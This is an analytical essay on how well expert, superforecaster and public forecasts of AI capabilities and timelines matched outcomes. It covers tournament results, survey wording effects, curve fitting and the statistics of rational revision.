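Karger and colleagues also conclude that economists disagree mainly about what AI will do to the economy, and much less about how fast AI will improve. This challenges Cunningham's (2025) argument that the dispute is mostly about AI itself. The four-part division slightly overstates the contrast because it merges slow and moderate progress into one scenario, so two economists who disagree about which of those is coming will appear to disagree about economics. The effect is probably small for growth in 2030, since the economists' median forecasts were 2.0% under slow progress and 2.6% under moderate progress. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may also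 have pictured different things when they read the same scenario.

Karger and colleagues use the averaged distribution to measure disagreement, and warn that it may not be well calibrated. For their main forecasts, they took the median of each quantile across respondents. The economists' 80% interval for growth in 2030 was then 1.0% to 4.0%. The averaged distribution would give roughly 0.6% to 4.4% if it were close to normal.

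The shares also depend on how well the stated intervals reflect what people know. If the economists are overprecise, their intervals are too narrow and the share due to disagreement is overstated. For example, if every interval for growth in 2030 should have been one and a half times as wide, each person's variance would be 2.25 times as large. Disagreement would then account for 8% of the total variance instead of 16%, and the overall standard deviation would rise from 1.5 to 2.1 percentage points.

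## How interval forecasts of AI capabilities compared with what happened

Many forecasts of AI capabilities can now be checked, and most of them were too low. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt began collecting probability distributions for the scores that AI would reach on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. One of them was MATH, a collection of problems from school mathematics competitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress so much that the scores fell far out in the upper tails of their distributions. (Superforecasters are people who ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in an earlier US government tournament, or who later earned the title on a public forecasting site.) It also reports that by the second year machine learning researchers were better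 calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a much larger test from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts to forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams, exchanged written arguments, and had incentives to be accurate and to persuade others. For quantities such as the cost of the largest AI training run, each person gave 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% quantiles.

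By mid-2025, the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes on four measures of AI progress.

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
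| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

For a benchmark, the percentage is presumably the chance of a score at least as high as the real one, since the chance of any exact score is tiny. If so, 80% intervals from the superforecasters as a group would have missed three of the four results, and 90% intervals would have missed one. The experts' 80% intervals would have missed only the Olympiad result, and their 90% intervals would have contained all four results.

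Experts led on the AI questions, but across all 38 questions in the tournament, superforecasters and experts answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be chance. Superforecasters and experts both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the typical participant.

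Individual forecasters did not beat two mechanical rules, one that assumes no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that never happened. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median still did not beat the rule that extends the trend.

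### Too narrow or too low?

The tournament's forecasters may have missed because their intervals were too narrow, as laboratory studies of overprecision would suggest, or because the intervals were centred too low. These errors need different remedies. Widening every interval around a centre that is too low will capture more of the results, but half of the extra width will cover scores that AI has already passed.

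A rough calculation can separate the two. If each group's distribution is treated as a normal curve, a result with a 9.3% chance of being reached or beaten is 1.32 standard deviations above the median. The four results then lie at these distances:

| | MATH | MMLU | QuALITY | Olympiad | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1.32 | 1.46 | 0.84 | 2.00 | 1.40 |
| Domain experts | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.16 | 1.37 | 0.75 |

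All eight distances are positive, and within each group they differ from one another by only about 0.5. If the intervals had been well centred but too narrow, the distances would have fallen on both sides of zero, and many would have been larger than 1 in magnitude. Raising the centres would therefore have fixed most of the problem. If the centres had stayed the same, the superforecasters would have needed intervals about one and a half times as wide to make distances of this size unremarkable, while the experts would not have needed wider intervals.

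These are group figures, though, and a group's distribution can be wide because its members disagree. Individual members' intervals may still have been much too narrow, and the published summary does not report how often each person's interval contained the result.

The centre of a forecast can be wrong because forecasters misjudge current conditions. *XPT forecasts on (some) Direct Approach model inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that the median forecast for the cost of the most expensive AI training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. By one estimate from the research organisation Epoch AI, training GPT-4 had already cost about $50 million in August 2022, two months before the tournament closed. Some teams had argued that training costs had been stable at around $10 million for several years. OpenAI had not published its spending, so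 the superforecasters started from too low an estimate of current costs.

The same comparison includes forecasts of annual growth in training costs up to 2050, which can't yet be judged right or wrong. The superforecasters' 90% interval ran from 6.4% to 11%, and the experts' from 5.7% to 19.5%. Neither overlaps with Epoch AI's 80% interval, which was based on past growth and ran from 34% to 91%. But if the cost of a $60 million training run grew by 91% a year, it would be more than ten times the world's present annual output by 2050, so growth has to slow at some point. The tournament's intervals also leave out most of the disagreement between people, because they run from the median of everyone's 5% quantiles to the median of their 95% quantiles. Averaging the ends of intervals has much the same effect.

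Nor did the forecasters simply expect too little of technology in general. They were too optimistic about green technology:

| Measure in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

The experts were closer on AI but further off on both climate forecasts. Adjusting all their forecasts towards faster progress would have improved the AI ones and made the climate ones worse.

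### Why four questions are not four tests

The four misses on the same side are weaker evidence of bias than four independent misses would be. Rapid improvement in language models after 2022 raised the scores on MATH, MMLU and QuALITY, and probably brought the Olympiad result forward too, so a forecaster who failed to foresee it would be wrong on all four questions.

Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives a 90% quantile for each of four benchmarks. Each score has a 10% chance of exceeding its quantile. The chance that all four do so depends on how closely the results are linked:

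| Correlation between the results | Chance that all four exceed their 90% quantiles |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | About 1 in 110 |
| 1 | 1 in 10 |

Four such misses would almost prove that the forecaster was badly calibrated if the questions were independent, but they are no more surprising than one miss if the questions are perfectly correlated.

Statisticians express this as an effective number of questions. If n questions have errors with a correlation of ρ, they reveal as much about a forecaster's average error as this many independent ones:

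$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

If the correlation between questions is 0.5, four questions give as much information as 1.6 independent ones, and a hundred give as much as 1.98. Adding more benchmarks can never bring the total to 2. The 0.5 is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the correlation for the tournament's questions, but AI benchmark scores tend to rise together.

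This weakens two conclusions a reader might draw from the tournament. The experts' better figures on AI may reflect one good judgment about the pace of progress rather than four. A single surprise would also push every result to the same side, even for a forecaster who doesn't usually guess low, so the pattern of distances doesn't show whether the centres are usually too low or were too low just once.

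Repeating a forecasting exercise at a later date is a better way to check for lasting bias than adding more benchmarks. A jump in capabilities during 2023 counts against forecasts made in 2022, but people forecasting in 2025 already knew about it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends frequent tournaments on milestones 6 to 24 months away, with separate records for researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. Steinhardt's early forecasts and the 2022 tournament covered largely different periods and were both too low, which makes a lasting bias more plausible, although two periods are still very few.

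### Forecasters who expected rapid progress

The median forecasts in a survey about 2025 were closer to the results. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, recruited 421 people through its newsletter and social media. They were an unusual group, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 and three quarters put the chance of an extremely bad outcome above 10%. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results at the end of the year.

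| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; 1 is a human expert's score) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
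| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who named technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, one was too high and two were clearly too low, so central estimates are not bound to be too low. Within the survey, people who expected human-level machines before 2030 did no better than those who expected them later, so the group's belief in rapid progress does not seem to explain the accurate forecasts.

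Some respondents also had an easier task than you would think from the starting values. Soon after the survey opened, OpenAI's o3 model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-bench score from 55% to 71.7%. The organisers updated the reference figures several weeks later, so early and late respondents started from different figures.

Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year, but it grew by a factor of 4.8. The baseline was also out of date, since it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure would have given $19.2 billion, so the old baseline explains only a small part of the error.

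The comparison uses medians, so it tests how well the forecasts were centred, not whether the intervals were wide enough. The results are also somewhat uncertain, because the RE-Bench figure covers five of the benchmark's seven tasks and only one of the latest models, and Epoch AI raised the OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% after publishing its analysis.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Since June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel every month, which allows repeated tests that a single tournament cannot provide. The panel has 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

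For most quantities, panellists give a 25% quantile, a median and a 75% quantile. The outer two form a central 50% interval. Half of all results should fall outside the interval, so overprecision can become apparent after fewer questions than with 90% intervals. However, panellists never state how likely they consider an extreme result.

The researchers fill that gap by fitting a beta or gamma distribution as closely as possible to each person's three stated quantiles and drawing random values from it. They then combine everyone's draws into a pooled distribution, which is a mixture of the individual ones. The tails of the pooled distribution therefore depend partly on the researchers' choice of curve. Two curves with identical quartiles can differ a hundredfold in the probability they give to a distant value, as the normal curve and the mixture with an uncertain spread did.

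Across the questions that allow this calculation, Murphy and colleagues attribute 49% of the variation to individuals' own uncertainty and 51% to disagreement between individuals. Disagreement accounted for only 16% in the economists' forecasts of growth for 2030, though overprecision would inflate both disagreement shares.

Some of the panel's published ranges show how much the experts disagree, but are easy to misread as uncertainty intervals. For example, the median expert expects AI to score 75% on FrontierMath by 2030, and 23% of experts have a median forecast of at least 90%, but this 23% is not the panel's probability of a score above 90%. An expert with a median of 75% may also consider 90% quite possible, and one with a median of 90% gives only an even chance of reaching it. Similarly, a chart of the middle half of experts' medians could be very narrow even if every expert were deeply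 uncertain.

### Coding problems and longer tasks

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, panellists forecast the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

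The question resolves on the highest score that any model reaches, so luck can only raise the answer. The institute has confirmed that the answer for 2026 will be at least 33%, even if models do worse on later sets of problems. Luck also matters more than the percentages suggest, because the set contained only 15 problems, as a reader of the institute's post pointed out. GPT-5.2 had therefore solved five. Before that, the four leading models had each solved one, and together they had solved three different problems.

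A model that can solve 14% of such problems in the long run has about a 5% chance of solving five or more out of 15. If ten such models tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 39%. Real models often succeed and fail on the same problems, so the true figure would be lower. Some of the median expert's error may therefore come from overlooking that the best of several scores on a small test can be high by chance, rather than from misjudging AI. This does not explain the error in the 2030 forecast, because AI reached the level predicted for five years ahead within weeks.

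A quarter of the superforecasters were less cautious and expected at least 60% by 2030. To judge the intervals rather than the median, we would need to know how many panellists' 50% intervals for 2026 contained 33%, which the published figures do not show.

The panel also forecast how long a task AI would be able to handle. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of a software task by how long skilled people need to do it. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds 80% of the time. When the survey opened on 20 April 2026, the longest 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview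 of Anthropic's Mythos model, with a time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes.

That result, which anyone who answered in the last three days could have seen, was still below the experts' median. On its own, it shows only that most of the progress expected for the year came in the first few months. But if time horizons doubled every four months from then on, the 80% horizon would pass 3.5 hours before the end of May and 8 hours in late October. The median expert gave even odds of reaching 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave even odds of reaching it by 2028.

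The four-month doubling time is only an illustration, but even a one-year doubling time would give nearly 5 hours by the end of 2026. The median forecasts for that date would be about right only if progress had almost stopped in May.

### A question with a two-year wait

In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute selected the seven problems in 2000, and only one had been solved by the time of the survey. The table shows the median expert's answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) beside those of Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who works with the institute.

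| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% |

The experts disagreed widely. For 2030, a quarter of them gave at least 50% and another quarter gave 10% or less.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Mayland explains that the panel's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute recognises the solution, so an announced proof is not enough. The Clay Institute's rules require publication in a suitable outlet, a wait of at least two years, and general acceptance among mathematicians. Five specialists would also have to agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the result would have been unlikely without it.

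A solution had to be published by the end of 2025 to qualify by the end of 2027, so the 2027 question will almost certainly resolve as "no", whatever AI has solved by then. A solution published by the end of 2028 could still count for the 2030 question, but recognition of the Poincaré conjecture's solution took more than seven years.

For the question as written, the median expert's 10% for 2027 was too high. Mayland noticed the two-year rule and cut the 2027 forecast almost to zero. The larger figure for 2030 was based mainly on a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Many of the panellists with low forecasts also cited the two-year rule, while others doubted that AI could do such mathematics at all. Both groups gave similar percentages, so readers can infer little from the median about how capable the experts expected AI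 to become.

The choice of measure also matters when judging predictions of AI's own forecasting ability. The panel predicted when AI would beat superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting questions. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives median predictions of 2028 from superforecasters, 2030 from experts and 2033 from the public. The Forecasting Research Institute has since announced that AI has reached parity with superforecasters. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024, when superforecasters worked mostly alone and made few updates. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services and so has an interest in the answer, but it is right that beating those forecasts is different from beating a team working today.

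### People and machines on numeric questions

Metaculus, whose users build forecasts from several weighted curves, runs a contest with enough numeric questions to compare human and machine distributions. From January to April 2026, it asked ten professional forecasters and the ten best of 173 AI bots the same 99 questions. Typical numeric questions in the wider contest were about Tesla's quarterly deliveries and the price of petrol. For numeric questions, Metaculus averaged each team's distributions into a mixture.

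The head-to-head score depends on the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams assigned to the actual result. A team gains by putting more probability near that result, and loses heavily if its distribution is narrow and misses. A positive score means the bots did better.

| Type of question | Second quarter of 2025 | Spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | −14.8 | −2.5 |
| Multiple choice | −32.9 | −5.0 |
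| Numeric | −23.2 | +3.5 |

The bots led on the 21 numeric questions, but that is too few for Metaculus to calculate a reliable margin of error. Over all 99 questions, the professionals led by 1.25 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead.

Metaculus also had to guard against scores that did not reflect skill. When the answer was a count, some bots had put all their probability on whole numbers, which people drawing curves on a screen could not do, so the organisers changed the format of those questions. The site rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, which prevents the bots' worst mistakes. In the bots' own ranking, the organisers gave less weight to some questions whose answers were likely to be correlated.

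A head-to-head score only compares the teams with each other, so two teams could tie even if both gave intervals that were too narrow. Checking whether either team is calibrated would require Metaculus to publish how often the results fell inside each team's 50% and 90% intervals. The questions also looked only a few months ahead and covered topics ranging from elections to the weather, so a good score on them is weak evidence about how well calibrated a forecaster's intervals for AI capabilities in 2030 are.

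## How stable forecasts of AI timelines are

AI timelines are forecasts of when AI will match people at most kinds of work. Published dates have moved by decades within a few years. People can now score forecasts of benchmark results, but they can't yet score most timelines, so the next best check is whether timelines stay the same when there is no good reason for them to change.

A published date can change because a forecaster answers differently on another day, the interviewer words the question differently, the analyst fits a different curve to the same answers, or new evidence arrives. Only new evidence is a good reason to revise. The other changes show how much of a date depends on the method rather than on knowledge about AI.

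### Asking the same people again

A test–retest study measures how much people's answers vary on their own by asking them the same question twice, close enough together that they learn nothing in between. Welsh and Begg came close to this design when they showed people the same pictures of circles more than once, and people's ranges for the same picture varied a great deal.

One AI forecaster who commented on the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) compared their own dates with those in the update, then withdrew the comparison, mainly because they had thought more carefully and not because of news. They admitted that their views were not very stable on reflection.

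The Forecasting Research Institute has asked its panel the same question twice, nine months apart. Panellists judged how important AI will be by 2040 on a scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Each panellist divided 100% probability among the levels, which gives an expected level. They were therefore forecasting the size of AI's impact by a fixed year rather than a date.

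Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both summer 2025 and spring 2026, the average answer rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. Individual answers moved much more than the averages did. While 74% of people stayed within one level of their first answer, 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

If the changes roughly follow a normal curve, those shares imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, several times the experts' average shift. All the experts had seen the same nine months of AI news, so it is hard to see why a tenth of them became much less impressed. Some probably interpreted the news differently, and others probably gave a different answer even though their views had not changed. If all the scatter were random, each answer would have an error of about 0.6 levels. That is an upper limit, because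 some experts must have changed their minds for good reasons.

### Fixed years and fixed probabilities

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys by AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley. In October 2023, it questioned 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal, about 15% of those it contacted. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the results. They randomly assigned each person to one of two ways of answering every question about dates:

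- With fixed probabilities, people said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%.
- With fixed years, people gave the chance of the milestone within 10, 20 and usually 50 years.

The two formats gave different forecasts, even though both ask for three points on the same curve and should agree on average. One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. With fixed probabilities, the median answers were 5, 20 and 50 years. With fixed years, which for this milestone were 10, 20 and 40, the median answers were 10%, 30% and 50%. The typical chance of reaching the milestone within 20 years was therefore 50% with fixed probabilities and 30% with fixed years.

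Grace and colleagues turned the answers into curves and averaged them. The average reached a 50% chance after 17 years when the question fixed the probabilities, and after 34 years when it fixed the years. The earlier surveys had found a gap in the same direction. The years printed in the question may act like preset bins, which also draw people's probabilities towards the scale they are shown. Grace and colleagues do not know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally, and their headline date falls between the two results.

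Grace and colleagues cite a related study that found a far larger effect of this kind. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI fell by a factor of nearly a million when the question included the odds of some very unlikely events as examples. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, since they are more used to numbers.

A forecast can also be misread as the answer to a different question. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say that AI in 2030 most closely resembled a "rapid progress" scenario. The average expert said 23%. The institute first reported this as a probability, then corrected the wording after readers objected in a discussion of *Introducing LEAP* (2025). The two are not interchangeable, because a panellist who is certain that 23% of colleagues will choose the rapid scenario gives the same answer as one who sees a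 23% chance that everybody will and a 77% chance that nobody will.

### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and colleagues also asked some respondents about "full automation of labor", which arrives when machines could do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. For both questions, they told respondents to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. Occupations are made up of tasks, so full automation should come no later than high-level machine intelligence, when machines could do every task. But the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, and didn't give the same chance for every occupation until 2116.

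The questions also differ in other ways. Only people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People asked about occupations first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to become automatable. Thinking about a surgeon may bring to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not. Some respondents may also have pictured physical work only when they read about occupations, or ignored the instruction about adoption. Grace and colleagues could not say which explanation is right, but the gap also appeared in 2016 and 2022, so it is not peculiar to one sample.

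This matters because most people hear only one of the dates. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) looked at 20 articles that cited the 2023 survey. Seven gave a date for human-level AI, and six of those gave only the date for tasks, which is 69 years earlier than the other.

### From three answers to one curve

Analysts need a full curve for each person, partly because the questions used different years. (The tasks question used 40 years where the others used 50 because of an old mistake that AI Impacts kept for consistency.) Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a family of lopsided curves often used for waiting times. Its density at t years from now is proportional to

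$$t^{\,k-1}e^{-t/s}$$

where k controls the shape and s the scale. Two adjustable numbers can match two answers exactly, but not usually three.

The typical answers happen to fit well. With k at 1.5 and s at 16.9, the curve reaches 10%, 50% and 90% after 4.9, 20 and 52.8 years, close to the median answers of 5, 20 and 50. Other people's answers fit badly. For one respondent, who gave a 90% chance of a milestone within 150 years, the fitted curve gave 99.98%. The fitting program minimised the squared difference between probabilities, so this error counted no more than turning a 50% into a 60%. In terms of odds, however, the fit changed the respondent's 9 to 1 into about 7,000 to 1.

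Adamczewski tried a different measure of fit, the log loss, which penalises such errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily:

$$-\sum_i\big[p_i\ln\hat p_i+(1-p_i)\ln(1-\hat p_i)\big]$$

Here p is the respondent's probability at each point and p̂ is the curve's. He also tried proprietary curves he designed to pass through all three points. More than 15% of the individual fits had been extremely poor before these changes, but neither change affected the combined forecast much.

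The method of combining forecasts mattered far more. Grace and colleagues averaged everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. Suppose five researchers give chances of 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 90% for 2040, and 40%, 90%, 97%, 99% and 100% for 2100. The mean rises from 32% to 85%, and the median rises from 5% to 97%. The median curve starts lower and ends higher, so the date looks more certain, although both curves come from the same five people.

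Averaging the years instead would not work, because a few people answered "never", which Grace and colleagues recorded as 100 million years. For all occupations, the mean answer for a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, and the median was 70.

Adamczewski's proposed summary uses the median and the flexible curves, and weights the tasks and occupations questions equally. All three rows below come from researchers' 2023 answers.

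| Question and method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions, flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation gives 2110 for even odds on occupations, compared with 2116 in the original.)

Adamczewski recommends quoting the range from 2048 to 2103 instead of a single year. This is an improvement, but the range is easy to misread. At 55 years, it is narrower than the range for either question alone, even though it combines two sets of answers that disagree, because the median leaves out most of the disagreement. For 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%, which Adamczewski shows as a shaded band. He has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean, and chose it mainly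 for convenience. An analyst who wants to allow for the chance that the outlying researchers are right should use the mean, which has a much wider range.

### What changed between survey rounds

AI Impacts ran similar surveys in 2016 and 2022. The year by which respondents gave even odds of machines doing every task moved from 2061 to 2060 between those two surveys, and then to 2047 in 2023. The one-year change between 2016 and 2022 isn't meaningful, because small corrections to the code and data also moved the 2022 forecast by a year, from the 2059 that Grace and colleagues originally reported to 2060.

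The 13-year change is more substantial. It is smaller than the 17-year gap between the two answer formats, but that gap cannot explain it because both rounds gave the two formats equal weight. Even the later of the two 2023 figures, 34 years away, was closer than the combined 2022 forecast, which was 37 years away by then. The 2023 survey drew on more conferences, but where Grace and colleagues checked, people from the original two gave very similar answers to the full sample. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the rounds, and new evidence is the most natural explanation for the change.

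The same news had less effect on near-term forecasts. For 32 narrower tasks, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 it moved later. Most of these tasks were less than ten years away, so their dates had less room to move. Still, the expected time to human-level AI fell by about a third, from 37 years to 24, which is a surprisingly large change for people who barely changed their forecasts for the steps toward it.

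Some forecasts did not change. In all three rounds, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up more than tenfold within two years of human-level AI, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. Different people answered each time, so the group's median was stable even if individuals' views were not. But this stability may not reflect firm views, because both figures are round numbers, which people with no firm view tend to pick.

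### Comparing definitions before dates

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revises its forecast dates every few months and gives reasons. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), its best-known work, describes a scenario in which AI overtakes people during 2027. At the time, the authors thought 2027 was the single most likely year, but their medians were later, as is normal for a distribution with a long tail of late dates.

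The group's later updates use different milestones, so a difference in dates may not mean that the group changed its forecast. The table compares these updates with the panel's and the survey's.

| Milestone | What AI must be able to do | Forecast | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather lose all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software | Kokotajlo's median: mid-2028 | April 2026 |
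| Superhuman AI Researcher | An AI company would rather use only AI researchers than only the world's best human ones | Likely during 2027 | November 2026 |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Beat top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 |
| Panel's artificial general intelligence (AGI) | Outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the human cost | Median expert: 2050 | April–May 2026 |
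| All tasks | Do every task better and more cheaply than human workers | Even odds by 2047 | October 2023 |
| All occupations | Do every occupation better and more cheaply | Even odds by 2116 | October 2023 |

The panel's date is the year in which most panellists will agree that AGI exists, assuming this happens before 2100. The median expert gave that an 80% chance. On that assumption, experts put a 25% chance on a date before 2039 and a 25% chance on one after 2065. If we include the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century, the year by which it has a 50% chance of arriving is closer to 2057 than to 2050.

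Differences in definition explain much, but not all, of the spread in the table. The AI Futures forecasters give AI roughly even odds of beating top experts before 2028, while the panel's median for beating a 90th-percentile professional, a lower bar, is more than two decades later. Costs and the time panellists need to reach agreement could account for a few years of that gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* similarly concludes that people who share definitions, training and data can still reach very different dates.

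### Reasons for the AI Futures revisions

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, an estimate they later raised to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* then moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, because of both new data and changed assumptions. Progress slower than the scenario's could still be faster than his earlier median had implied.

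Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) changed their forecasting method in August, and their dates became only slightly earlier. The original model extrapolated the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they explain that nobody knows what length of task would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any length would. They added two other approaches, one based on how much AI speeds up programmers and one based on AI companies' revenue. The similarity between the old and new dates is reassuring, although forecasters who already have a date in mind may look less hard for faults in a method that agrees with it.

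The November revision came after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts this to a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, even the authors' most aggressive forecast had put the probability of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. Kokotajlo had previously put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. All of the authors now think one will probably arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

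There was a good reason for that revision, but the exact date still depends on the curve used. A model that combines the METR estimate with the group's earlier assumptions gives a median of February 2027. Extending recent trends in AI's research judgment gives July or September 2027, and extending programmers' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. The methods therefore give dates more than a year apart from much the same evidence. The METR estimate also has a wide range, and a speed-up of 1.3 instead of 2 would have been much less surprising.

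### A test for revisions

A forecaster who revises often may be responding properly to news or overreacting to it. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, found a way to tell the difference on average without knowing what the news was. It works for a yes-or-no event, such as whether a certain kind of AI will exist by the end of 2030. If p is the forecaster's probability, p(1 − p) measures the uncertainty. It is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is sure. For a rational forecaster, the expected sum of squared revisions equals the expected fall in uncertainty:

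$$E\Big[\sum_t (p_{t+1}-p_t)^2\Big]=E\big[p_0(1-p_0)-p_T(1-p_T)\big]$$

The proof takes one line of algebra. For a single revision, the squared change minus the fall in uncertainty equals

$$(2p_t-1)(p_t-p_{t+1})$$

A rational forecaster cannot expect to revise their forecast in a particular direction, because if they expected to raise it later, they should raise it now. The second bracket therefore has an expected value of zero, and so does the whole expression. If a forecaster's squared revisions keep exceeding the fall in their uncertainty, they are changing their mind a lot without learning much.

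Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities over a year:

| Update | Probability | Squared revision | p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | | 0.16 |
| First | 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Second | 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Third | 60% | 0.09 | 0.24 |

The squared revisions add up to 0.22, but uncertainty has risen by 0.08 instead of falling. If the event then happens, the final revision from 60% to 100% adds another 0.16. The total is 0.38, more than twice the 0.16 that a rational forecaster starting at 20% would expect.

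This proves very little, because the rule concerns averages. Someone forecasting whether two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads starts at 25%, so the expected total is 0.19. If the first toss lands heads, the forecast moves to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, for a total of 0.31. A forecaster who does nothing wrong will therefore exceed the expected total half the time.

Augenblick and Rabin calculated how large the sum of squared changes in a single series of forecasts must be to give strong evidence of irrationality. For a forecast that starts at 20% and ends in certainty, their formula gives about 2.2, which would take roughly 24 swings of 30 percentage points each. They think the true threshold is lower, but a handful of updates will not reach it. Too little movement in a single series can never show irrationality, because a rational forecaster may have received no important news.

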